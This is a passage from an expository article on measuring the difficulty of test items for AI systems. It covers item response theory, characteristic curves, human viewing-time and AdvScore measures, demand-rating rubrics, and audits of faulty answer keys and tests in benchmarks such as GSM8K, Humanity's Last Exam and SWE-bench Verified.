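This probably happened because the estimator had learned only from ordinary digits. It could learn which shapes and strokes make a sharp digit hard, but not how blur affects a classifier. Another result in the same paper supports this explanation. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave a digit estimator 1,000 pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format, and it rated them at −2.75 on average, against −3.10 for digits. The estimator rated the clothing as easier than heavily blurred digits, even though a picture of a shirt has no correct answer as a digit. A low estimate is therefore no evidence that an input is easy when the input is unlike the estimator's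 training data.

It is still quite plausible that blur makes digits hard. Testing this would require running the 1,000 reference systems on the blurred digits, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reused the difficulties measured on the originals. If most of the reference systems also failed, the blurred digits would be hard by definition, though partly because those systems had also learned from sharp digits.

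Even a measured difficulty may not hold after the input changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, in English and six other languages. Difficulty differed significantly from the English version for 21% of the questions in Spanish, with an average shift of 1.1 units, and for 27% in Japanese, with an average shift of 1.4 units. These shifts alone would cause some false alarms for a developer who used the English difficulties to judge answers in Japanese.

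The watermarked digits are a problem for the opposite reason. The classifier made no errors when it was expected to make two, but a system of the same ability would also get all 1,000 right about one time in seven without the watermark, so the result isn't enough to raise an alarm. A shortcut can barely improve the results on a test this easy, so the check would be much more likely to detect a watermark on harder images.

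MNIST is an awkward dataset for trying the method for other reasons too. The classifier's ability depends on just two errors. With five errors, it would have been 2.2 instead of 3.1, although the expected number of errors under heavy blur would still be only about nine. Difficulty is also hard to measure for easy instances, which nearly every system gets right. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues discarded instances rated outside −6 to 6, most of which every system had solved. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) found that when the language models standing in for students are too similar in ability, difficulty estimates become unreliable, especially for easy questions, and the whole scale shrinks.

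The formula also has no place for careless mistakes. A system of ability 4 should make about one error in 1,000 instances of difficulty −3. If it also slips on 1% of everything it attempts, it will make about 11 and set off an alarm, although nothing about those particular instances caused the errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a four-parameter version that allows for this:

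$$P(U_{ji}=1) = c_i + \frac{d_i-c_i}{1+\exp\left(-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)\right)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the chance of success by guessing, and $d_i$ is the highest chance of success that the most capable systems can reach. The formula predicts the 11 errors if $c_i = 0$ and $d_i = 0.99$.

### Characteristic curves

A developer can avoid depending on the exact formula by sorting the instances into bins by difficulty and plotting the system's accuracy in each bin. This plot is called a characteristic curve. The one-parameter formula predicts a smooth S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for easy instances, falls as difficulty increases, and passes through 50% where difficulty equals ability. A real curve can have any shape, and a departure from the S shows at which difficulties the system behaves unexpectedly.

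Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plotted accuracy against difficulty for several image classifiers, designed between 2012 and 2019, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. AlexNet and GoogLeNet had similar average accuracy, but GoogLeNet did better on the hard photographs. Of the two newest classifiers, DenseNet was very reliable on easy photographs and poor on hard ones, while EfficientNet's accuracy varied the least with difficulty. DenseNet's pattern is more useful to a developer who has to know when to trust a classifier, because it fails mostly where difficulty predicts it will.

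A curve of accuracy against difficulty is only as reliable as its difficulty values. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used predicted difficulties in a test with printed letters, and three of their classifiers became more accurate again on the letters predicted to be hardest. Those classifiers may have had some unusual strength, but the estimator may equally have rated some easy letters as hard.

Instances in the same difficulty bin can also share other features that affect the results. *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty* (Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues, 2022) tested 18 classifiers on three datasets by adding random noise to the inputs and measuring how closely each classifier's answers matched those it gave without noise. As expected, noise usually changed more answers on hard instances. But on a set of handwritten digits, three classifiers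 that use decision trees or rules changed more of their answers on the easiest digits than on moderately hard ones. The digits in the easiest bin were mostly sixes. One of the classifiers labelled 479 of the digits in that bin as 6 before the noise and only 256 afterwards. It changed so many answers there because it had trouble with noisy sixes, not with easy digits in general.

### Reweighting a score by difficulty

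Characteristic curves also make it possible to separate a change in the system from a change in the test. Developers often replace a test that has become too easy with an adversarial benchmark, which in this context means one filled with instances that existing systems fail. Scores then drop, and the drop alone does not reveal whether a new model is worse or only faces harder questions. In 2023 Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, proposed a way to find out. Overall accuracy is a weighted sum over the levels of difficulty $h$:

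$$R = \sum_h p(h)\,R_h, \qquad R_h = \sum_x p(x\mid h)\,R(x)$$

Here $p(h)$ is the share of the test at level $h$, $R_h$ is the system's accuracy at that level, and $p(x\mid h)$ is the probability of drawing instance $x$ from the instances at that level. The values of $R_h$, which are the points of the characteristic curve, depend on $p(x\mid h)$ but not on $p(h)$. Two tests with the same mix of instances within each level therefore give a system the same curve, however many hard instances each test contains. The developer can then compute the score on the second test without running it, by averaging the values of $R_h$ from the first test, weighted by the second test's $p(h)$.

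To test this, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues built harder versions of three image collections. In the simplest version, half the images were an ordinary sample and half were the hardest of those remaining. They trained new models on the harder sets, drew each model's curve with five levels of difficulty, and used it to predict the model's accuracy on the original data. They then ran the models on the original data to check the predictions. The table gives average accuracy over 20 repetitions, in per cent. For the last column, they also made every class equally common among the added hard images.

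| | CIFAR-10, convolutional network | CIFAR-10, simple network | Fashion-MNIST, simple network, classes rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model on original data | 77.1 | 43.2 | 78.3 |
| New model on harder data | 69.1 | 26.6 | 65.4 |
| New model on original data, calculated | 76.4 | 33.6 | 78.8 |
| New model on original data, measured | 76.7 | 33.8 | 75.0 |

The convolutional network, a standard design for images, scored 8 points lower in the second row than in the first. According to the calculation, nearly all of this drop came from the harder test. The measurement confirms it, since the new model scored only 0.4 points lower on the original data. The simple network's score dropped by about 17 points, and the version trained on the harder set still scored 9 points lower on the original data, so that training had made it considerably worse. A developer who saw only the scores on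 the harder data could not have told these two cases apart.

The method failed in the last column, where the calculation suggests that training on the harder images did no harm but measured accuracy fell by more than 3 points. Rebalancing the classes had changed the mix of images within the levels of difficulty. The appendix, *Further Details on Examining Adversarial Evaluation*, shows that shirts are the hardest class in Fashion-MNIST and that trousers and bags are among the easiest. To balance the classes, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues had to add fewer hard shirts and a larger number of unusual trousers and bags. The network apparently classified these more accurately than shirts with the same rated difficulty, so its curve on the harder set was too high for the original data.

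This is a serious limitation, because the same thing happens whenever new data contain a different kind of instance, as they do under most distribution shifts. But the failure is also informative if the developer can measure accuracy on both tests. If the measured score differs from the calculated one by more than chance and coarse bins would produce, the instances within the levels have changed in a way that affects the system's accuracy. Comparing the two scores is then another version of the test for unexpected errors.

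The calculation also requires the first test to have instances at every difficulty level that matters in the second. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in 25 current benchmarks, most of them for language models, after rescaling each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the five largest gaps together covered half the scale. Sun and colleagues proved that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than a benchmark's largest gap, the benchmark may fail to detect the improvement, however many times the developer runs it. By the same reasoning, it may fail to detect a new weakness in that range.

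They also put a limit on how far an unsuitable mix of difficulties can distort a comparison between two models. If $D_B$ is one model's lead on the benchmark and $D_\mu$ is its lead on the mix that the developer cares about, then

$$|D_B - D_\mu| \le L\,W_1$$

Here $W_1$ is the average distance along the scale that the benchmark's instances would have to move to match the desired mix, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the lead changes with difficulty. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has a $W_1$ of 0.164 from an even spread of difficulties. If the lead changes by at most 5 percentage points over each tenth of the scale, $L$ is 0.5 and the benchmark could misstate the lead by up to 8 points. Two models separated by less than that could rank in the opposite order on an evenly spread test.

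### What an alarm rules out

When observed and expected accuracy differ by more than chance would explain, and the estimates of difficulty and ability are sound, difficulty is not the whole cause of the failures. The alarm does not identify the other cause. Suppose a developer received the adversarial, medium-blur and heavy-blur digits as three batches, with only their estimated difficulties and error rates, and wasn't told which was which. All three would set off the alarm, and the developer couldn't tell from the numbers which batch had been designed to make the classifier fail and which two were blurred. A batch of ordinary digits with wrong answer keys would look the same. The size of the gap doesn't identify the cause either, because a shortcut can cause a few errors or hundreds, depending on how often its cue is missing.

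The lack of an alarm is also weak evidence that a system is sound. The watermarked digits did not set one off, and photographs of landbirds at lakes would not either if most of the reference population judged birds by their background.

A poor difficulty estimate can cause an alarm by itself, so it makes sense to check the estimate before looking for defects in the system. The developer can run a few systems from the reference population on the same batch. If systems of similar ability also fail, the estimator has probably underestimated the batch's difficulty, or the systems share a weakness, or the answer key is wrong. If they mostly succeed, the batch is not hard for systems of that ability, and the failures probably come from something particular to the system being tested.

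## Measuring difficulty without relying on AI results

When every available system fails on the same photographs, a developer can't tell from the results whether the photographs are hard or the systems share a shortcut. To find out, the developer needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on AI results. Researchers have mostly measured how quickly people succeed at a task or how many of them do, and more recently have also rated what each task requires.

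### The time people need to recognise an image

People recognise most photographed objects almost instantly, but some photographs take longer. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, turned this delay into a measure of difficulty. They took 2,500 photographs from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a collection of household objects that people photographed in their own homes. ObjectNet's designers wanted to remove the spurious cues that are common in photographs from the web. The 5,000 photographs covered the same 50 kinds of object in both collections, such as hammers, bananas and teddy bears, and Mayo and colleagues cropped each one around the object. Every trial had four steps:

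1. A cross appears on the screen for half a second to fix the viewer's gaze.
2. The photograph appears for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds.
3. A scrambled version of the photograph replaces it for half a second, which interrupts any further processing of the image.
4. The viewer picks the object's name from a list of all 50, guessing if necessary, with no time limit.

A photograph's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most viewers correctly name what it shows. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration, and nobody saw the same photograph twice. In total, 2,647 people gave about 200,000 answers.

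Seven viewers give only a rough measure of a single photograph's difficulty. If 70% of people could recognise an object in 50 milliseconds, there would still be a 13% chance that fewer than four of the seven viewers would, and the photograph's recorded viewing time would then be too long. The measure is more reliable for comparing large groups of photographs.

*What takes the brain so long* (2020) suggests why some images take longer to recognise. Its participants recognised whole objects after 50 milliseconds, but they needed far longer to do equally well on "minimal images", small crops that show barely enough of an object to be recognisable. The paper proposes that a whole object contains many redundant clues, so one quick pass through the visual system is enough, whereas people have to work out a minimal image part by part.

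Mayo and colleagues found that hard photographs are rare in both collections. Nearly 90% of a typical benchmark score comes from photographs that are easy for people. They also found that the two collections are about equally hard for people, although classifiers do much worse on ObjectNet. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two of the classifiers they tested. ResNet-152 was trained on ImageNet, while CLIP was trained on a much larger collection of captioned images.

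| Minimum viewing time | ResNet-152 on ImageNet | ResNet-152 on ObjectNet | CLIP on ImageNet | CLIP on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 milliseconds | 93.8 | 85.5 | 98.1 | 97.4 |
| 100 milliseconds | 93.7 | 68.7 | 92.6 | 88.7 |
| 10 seconds | 72.7 | 30.7 | 72.3 | 70.1 |

On the hardest ImageNet photographs, the two classifiers are equally accurate. On ObjectNet photographs that take people just as long, CLIP does nearly as well as before, but ResNet-152 gets fewer than a third right. Difficulty can't explain that drop. If these photographs were much harder than the ImageNet ones, CLIP should have struggled with them too. The likely cause is a distribution shift, since ObjectNet looks different from the photographs that ResNet-152 learned from. (Mayo and colleagues also gave every classifier except CLIP extra training on ImageNet photographs of the 50 objects, which may have widened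 the gap.)

The shift to ObjectNet still lowers accuracy more for harder photographs. ResNet-152's accuracy falls by 8 points for the easiest photographs and 42 points for the hardest, and most of the classifiers that Mayo and colleagues tested show the same pattern. By contrast, people in a controlled laboratory named nearly every object correctly when they had 10 seconds, even in the hardest photographs.

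Viewing time measures only how hard it is to recognise one object, already cropped out of its surroundings, whose name the viewer knows. Someone who has never heard of a kuvasz won't identify one however long they look. Viewing time also doesn't show what makes a photograph hard. Mayo and colleagues compared viewing times with existing labels for pose, lighting and other features of ImageNet photographs, and found no correlation.

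### Questions that people can answer and models cannot

For questions that depend on knowledge, the obvious human measure is the share of people who answer correctly. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, combine human and machine results in a measure called AdvScore, which should be high for questions that people can answer and language models cannot. They fit the two-parameter response model to people and language models together, so that both have an ability on the same scale. For each question $i$ they then calculate

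$$\mu_i = P_i(\theta_H) - P_i(\theta_M), \qquad \text{AdvScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i}{1+\delta_i}\,(1+\kappa_i)$$

Here $P_i(\theta)$ is the predicted chance that someone of ability $\theta$ answers correctly. $\theta_H$ is roughly the average ability of the better half of the people, and $\theta_M$ is the same for the models. If $\theta_H$ is 1, $\theta_M$ is 0, and the question has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, the predicted chances are 73% and 27%, so the margin $\mu_i$ is 0.46.

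The other two terms adjust the margin for the quality of the question. $\delta_i$ measures how much the predicted chance of success varies among the most able participants, which Sung and colleagues treat as a sign of ambiguity. $\kappa_i$ is a bonus for questions that separate more able from less able participants. Its integral definition reduces to $1-\exp(-a_i)$ when the discrimination $a_i$ is positive.

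Sung and colleagues calculated the average score for four collections of questions, using ten language models from 2020 to 2024. Their own collection, AdvQA, had the highest average, 0.31. Its writers could see how several AI systems responded as they wrote. One of its questions asks who is president of the country that the second letter of BRICS stands for. The human answer was "Putin", while GPT-4 named the country, "Russia", instead of its president. An older trivia collection, TrickMe, scored 0.13. It had been the most adversarial of the four in 2020, but models had since caught up. The other two, FM2 and Bamboogle, had negative averages, meaning that the better models outperformed the better people.

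AdvScore is more useful for ranking whole collections than for finding particular questions. The response model gives each person or AI model a single ability, and a higher ability means a better predicted chance on every question with positive discrimination. The sign of the margin on all those questions therefore depends only on whether the people or the AI models are abler overall. Every question in AdvQA got a positive score. One question in Bamboogle asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. It scored −0.365, even though 45% of people and 17% of AI models got it right. Sung and colleagues take such cases as evidence that raw success rates are misleading. It seems more likely that the response model has hidden a real exception, which is what someone looking for a defect wants to find. Estimating each question's difficulty separately for people and for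 AI models would avoid the problem.

The discount for ambiguity does not work as intended either. "What is a capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous, because the answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. Sung and colleagues expect such a question to have a discrimination near 0, which puts everyone's predicted chance of answering correctly close to 50%. The chances then hardly vary among the most able people, so $\delta_i$ is close to 0 and there is almost no discount. The question still gets a low score because its margin is also close to 0, but so would a clear question with the same discrimination. People removed most of the bad questions from AdvQA. The writers produced 399 questions, and 182 remained after an editor and the expert players objected to the rest.

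### Rating what a task demands

Both human measures require new participants for every new set of images or questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate the question itself on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding what other people think. Five cover kinds of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would take to do it. Researchers use a similar measure of time to describe tasks for software agents. A separate rating accounts for lucky guesses.

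Each scale has a rubric, a written guide that describes levels 0 to 5+ and gives three examples of each. The levels on the knowledge scales correspond to stages of education. Level 3 is high school, level 4 is an undergraduate degree, and level 5+ is graduate study or research.

One of the examples is a mathematics problem that asks for the smallest possible number of pieces when a polygon with 2,019 corners is cut along every diagonal joining a corner to the third corner after it. The rubrics rate this 5+ for logical reasoning but only 1 for spatial reasoning, because solving it takes mostly logical argument and little picturing of the polygon. Each diagonal crosses four others, which makes 4,038 crossings and up to 6,058 pieces. Each point where three diagonals meet reduces the number of pieces by one, and there can be at most 1,009 such points, so the answer is 5,049. The problem would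 also get 0 for knowledge of applied sciences such as medicine or engineering, as a similar geometry problem does in that rubric. If a model fails on it, weak logical reasoning is a much more likely explanation than weak spatial reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, they asked five people to rate a sample and settle on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with this consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

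They then measured the abilities of 15 language models on the same scales. To measure a model's ability in natural science, for example, they fit a characteristic curve to its answers, using only questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for natural science. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes through 50%, which was 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. The calculation uses no other model's results, so the measured ability does not change when better models come out.

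The 18 abilities form a profile that a developer can compare with the demands of a question. In a four-scale example from Zhou and colleagues, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail on a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. A failure on a question whose demands are all well below the system's abilities would need another explanation.

Estimates of very high ability are less certain than they look. The best models still answered many of the level 5+ questions correctly, so their curves had not fallen to 50% where the data ended. To fit these curves, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point at level 20, where every model is assumed to fail completely, and gave it half the total weight. An ability estimate above 5 therefore depends heavily on that assumption. Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales with a second set of rubrics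 for questions at level 5 and above.

The ratings can also be used to predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on the 18 demands and the rating for guessing. They compared these forests with two kinds of predictor that use the question's text. One uses numerical summaries of the words, and the other is a language model trained for this task. The table shows how well each kind of predictor separated right answers from wrong ones, on the usual scale where guessing scores 0.5. Scores are averaged over the models, with more accurate models weighted more heavily.

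| | Demand ratings | Word summaries | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings are no better than the trained language model, but they do better on new ones. On new benchmarks, the word summaries do slightly worse than guessing. The predictor that uses them probably learned a shortcut, which was to recognize words typical of the easy benchmarks in its training data.

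The demand ratings have a clearer advantage for estimating how many errors to expect. The chances of success predicted from them differed from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks, while the trained language model's predictions were off by about 4 and 12 points.

The predictions are worse for some models than others. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the prediction score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such drops to a shortage of very hard questions and to combinations of demands that the training questions did not cover. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary released after *Nature* published the work, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4o's prediction score was 0.88 on familiar tasks, 0.85 on new tasks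 and 0.83 on new benchmarks. If the 88% comes from the first of these scores, it does not mean 88 out of 100 predictions were right.

The main advantage of demand ratings for diagnosis is that they are based on the question rather than on anyone's success in answering it, so a shortcut that every model shares can't raise them. Unfamiliarity also gets its own rating, although GPT-4o can only estimate how often a question has appeared online or in textbooks. The main weakness is that the ratings depend entirely on the rubrics. If a task is hard for a reason that none of the 18 scales covers, the ratings will understate its difficulty.

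Ratings can also help correct a diagnosis based on a benchmark's name. One set of civil service examination questions is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that it also requires considerable ability on most of the other scales, so a model could do badly on it without being bad at logic.

### When people and machines disagree

Test cases that are hard for people are mostly hard for AI systems too. Every classifier that Mayo and colleagues list was less accurate on photographs that people needed 10 seconds to recognise than on those they recognised in 17 milliseconds. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of questions in mathematics, science and language, then asked people which of two questions was harder. People agreed with the estimates for most pairs.

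But noise alone doesn't explain the disagreements between people and the estimates, because it should mostly affect pairs of questions that are nearly equal in difficulty. In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, the disagreements were spread evenly over pairs with small and large differences in estimated difficulty, so some questions with a much higher estimated difficulty seem easier to people.

In 2024, Zhou and other researchers reported in *Nature* that the language models of the time failed on tasks that people find easy. A year later, the paper on general scales still described models that could solve very hard college-level mathematics problems but struggled with some basic arithmetic.

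When a model fails a question that people find easy, the failure may be evidence of a defect. A person who can do college mathematics can add, so a system that can do college mathematics but can't add has presumably learned something other than what we thought. Tests that look for easy questions that models get wrong rely on this reasoning. Mayo and colleagues add that human difficulty is also a practical measure because it is stable. Models change quickly, and a measure based on their results changes with them, so a test built around that measure may be hard only for the current models.

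Human difficulty may also be the wrong measure for AI systems. Some benchmarks use it to label their questions, as with the five levels in the MATH collection and the experts' ratings in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Sun and colleagues point out that these labels mainly reflect how hard a question seems to people, not how hard it is for current language models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) also questions the use of human labels for language models. People find some things hard for reasons that do not apply to a machine. One of Sung and colleagues' participants had "no idea" who directed the highest-grossing film, whereas GPT-4 had been trained on enough text to name James Cameron. Zhou and colleagues left working memory and processing speed out of their scales because these tell us little about AI systems, though both matter a great deal in people.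 If people and AI systems have different limits, a failure on something that people find easy may be normal for a machine.

Human success is better evidence than human difficulty for diagnosing a machine's failure. When nearly everyone can name the object in a photograph, the photograph must contain enough information to identify it, so missing information can't explain a classifier's failure. Success is weaker evidence for trivia, because people use knowledge that is not in the question. When people struggle, that is little evidence of whether a machine should struggle too. It would therefore be a mistake to use human difficulty as the $b_i$ in the response formula and expect it to predict a machine's errors, but it makes sense to use human success to look for weaknesses that all the machines share.

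Human success on a test case still does not show whether a machine that failed it has a defect or lacks an ability that people happen to have. Comparing the machine with a system of equal ability but different training can help, as it did with ResNet-152 and CLIP. Developers can rarely find two language models matched in this way, so it is more practical to compare a question's demands with the model's own abilities.

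## Ruling out faulty test items

Comparing a question's difficulty with a model's ability is worthless if the answer key is wrong. One question in MMLU asks what makes a statistical model parsimonious. The right answer is that it explains the data with as few variables as possible, but the key gives "Includes too many variables", so a language model that knows the term loses a point. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, list this among the faulty questions they found in nine widely used benchmarks.

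If a question's answer key is wrong, the question looks too hard in a table of results, because most good systems are marked wrong on it. A developer who accepts that result might look for a shortcut the system learned, or collect new training data, even though the system answered correctly. It makes sense to check the question and its answer first, since this usually takes far less work than either.

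The scoring script can also be at fault, even when the question and the answer key are right. One GSM8K problem asks for the total price of 20 popsicles and 4 ice cream bars, which is $7. The script on one public leaderboard marked "$7" as correct and "$7.00" as wrong. Finding this fault requires reading the systems' answers as well as the question and the key.

### How a wrong key affects the results

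Suppose six systems attempt four questions, and we also know their scores on the rest of the benchmark.

| | Score on the rest | Sound question | Question with a wrong key | Question too hard for all six | Question with a missing diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| System B | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System C | 60% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| System D | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
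| System E | 80% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System F | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation with score** | | 0.68 | −0.62 | none | none |

Systems A and C passed the question that had the wrong answer key because they guessed, or because they made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. The best systems gave the right answer and were marked wrong. Success on this question falls as ability rises, so the two-parameter response model would give it a negative discrimination.

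The last two columns are identical, although one question is fair and the other is unanswerable. When every system fails a question, the results don't vary with ability, so no correlation can be calculated. This is a serious gap on the hardest tests, which contain many questions that every system fails.

Models' answers can help identify faulty items. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, expect leading models to disagree with the answer key when the key is wrong, and with each other when the question is badly written. But models may also give scattered answers to a question that is too hard, and models with the same misconception will agree on a wrong answer, so someone still has to work out the right answer.

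### Using statistics to find suspect questions

A benchmark may have thousands of questions, so Truong and colleagues use language models' results to decide which questions people should read. They took the models' answers, marked right or wrong, from HELM, a public leaderboard that covered 40 to 91 models on each of the nine benchmarks.

Their method starts from a common assumption, that a model's average score captures everything its answers reveal about its ability. If so, exchanging a right answer on one question for a right answer on another can't change the estimate of ability. This is only possible if the odds of success on the two questions stay in the same ratio at every level of ability, which leads to the one-parameter response model. In that model, the chance of success on every question rises with ability. Models that do well on one question should therefore tend to do well on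 any other, and a question that is negatively related to the rest is suspect. Truong and colleagues measure this in three ways:

1. The item-total correlation compares the results on a question with the models' total scores, much like the last row of the table above.
2. The tetrachoric correlation compares two questions. It treats each right answer as a sign that some hidden, continuous level of skill has passed a threshold, and estimates how the two hidden levels are related. Suppose that out of 80 models, 10 get both questions right, 30 get only the first, 30 get only the second and 10 get neither. The tetrachoric correlation is then −0.71. Each question's score is its average correlation with all the others.
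3. The scalability coefficient adds up a question's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with the variation that chance would produce. For question $i$, where $U_i$ stands for the models' results on it,

$$Z_i \propto \frac{\sum_{k\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(U_i,U_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k\neq i}\mathrm{Var}(U_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(U_k)}}$$

They tried all three on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which Vendrow and colleagues had already identified as faulty. Each statistic flagged these faulty questions faster than two simpler measures of disagreement between models. But each flagged most of its faulty questions early and then slowed down, and the three statistics did not all flag the same ones.

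For the main experiment, Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in each benchmark by average tetrachoric correlation, starting with the most suspect, and gave reviewers the first 50 from each. Two licensed medical professionals checked the three medical tests, a native Thai speaker checked a collection of Thai examinations, and one of AIR-Bench's designers checked that safety test. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) were faulty.

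The reviewers' standards affect this figure. One MMLU question asks for the factors of $36-9x^2$, and the answer key gives $9(2-x)(2+x)$. The reviewer counted the key as incorrect because $(6-3x)(6+3x)$ is also a factorisation, but many teachers would take "factor" to mean "factor completely". Reviewing a random sample of unflagged questions in the same way would show how much the ranking helps. On GSM8K, 50 questions drawn at random would include four or five of the 88 known faulty ones.

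Truong and colleagues also tried using a language model for the first review. They gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions, along with the answer key and several models' answers, and asked it to judge whether each question was valid and explain why. Human reviewers found that about 30 of the questions were faulty, and in 93% of those the fault was in the scoring. The scoring faults came from the leaderboard's script, so a better script would remove them without changing the questions. Truong and colleagues report that o1 identified faulty questions with 98% precision. This figure is probably its accuracy over all 100 questions, since a single false alarm among about 30 flagged questions would reduce precision to about 97%.

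The statistics require results from many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Most of the questions also have to be sound. In an earlier draft, Truong and colleagues simulated 100 models answering 200 questions, and about half of the questions had negative discrimination. Tetrachoric correlation and scalability did no better than chance at finding those questions, presumably because results on each one were consistent with those on the many other faulty questions. Only the discrimination estimated by a fitted two-parameter model identified them.

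### Publishing results item by item

Outsiders can run these checks only if developers publish each system's result on each question. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that they should. Average scores on MMLU have risen steadily, but averages can't show whether models have improved or were trained on the questions, or which questions are now too easy to be useful. The paper compares reporting only averages to publishing the average mark in an exam and withholding everything else. In education, test designers try out each question on a sample of people before using it and keep monitoring it afterwards, since a sudden change in its statistics can mean that it has leaked.

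Jiang and colleagues want developers to release the test conditions, the content of each item, and every response with its score. They have started a repository called OpenEval to hold this data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* dataset already contains right-or-wrong results for 180 models on 21,905 questions.

Published questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models. Publishing only a table of 0s and 1s avoids this and is enough to calculate the statistics, but it would not show that a script had rejected "$7.00". A reasonable compromise would be to publish the table and give the full responses to auditors privately.

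### What audits have found

Audits of widely used tests have found many faulty items, though how much these items affect scores varies widely. The last column of the table gives the share of the models' errors that disappeared after the auditors corrected or removed faulty items.

| Test | Items reviewed | Result of the review | Errors that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 300 | 30 faulty | 77% |
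| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 27 faulty | 48% |
| Winograd (ambiguous references) | 200 | 5 faulty | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 1,143 repaired, 689 uncertain | 11 to 15% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 138 of 500 | 82 faulty | Not reported |
| SWE-Bench Pro (longer software tasks) | 286 of 731 | 200 to 249 faulty | Not reported |

The first three rows come from Vendrow and colleagues, who revised parts of fifteen older benchmarks. Developers were abandoning many of these because the best models scored about 90 to 95% and people blamed the remaining errors on bad labels. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels, removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks.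 Faulty items had caused more than half the errors on eight of the fourteen benchmarks where they could make the comparison, but only 5% of the errors on high school mathematics questions from MMLU. Corrections can also change rankings. Truong and colleagues report that the language model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second best on GSM8K after corrections.

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions in many subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse found about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers to be wrong or misleading, judging by the published literature. The original expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully.

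*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then checked the whole collection. Subject experts judged each question and answer, several language models attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts decided which items to accept. They accepted 668 without changes. For items that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the internal experts chose the final version. In some of the 1,143 repaired items, only the explanation was wrong, an error that does not affect scores.

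On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33% to 43%. On those where the question or answer had changed, it rose from 14% to 52%, so the model still failed almost half of them after the repair. Some of the gain may not be genuine, because language models helped with the checking. If the experts relied too much on the models' answers, the new answer key would favour the models.

Coding benchmarks usually grade a system's code by running tests on it, and those tests can be faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. The most common fault was a test that required details the problem description did not mention. In one case, the tests imported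 a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution failed if it gave the function any other name.

OpenAI did not report corrected scores. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, and the best models were failing about 19%, so faults could account for most of those failures, but not all, because models had passed some of the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, the model mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention, which it had apparently learned from the project's release notes. Success on a faulty item can therefore be evidence that the item, or its solution, was in the training data.

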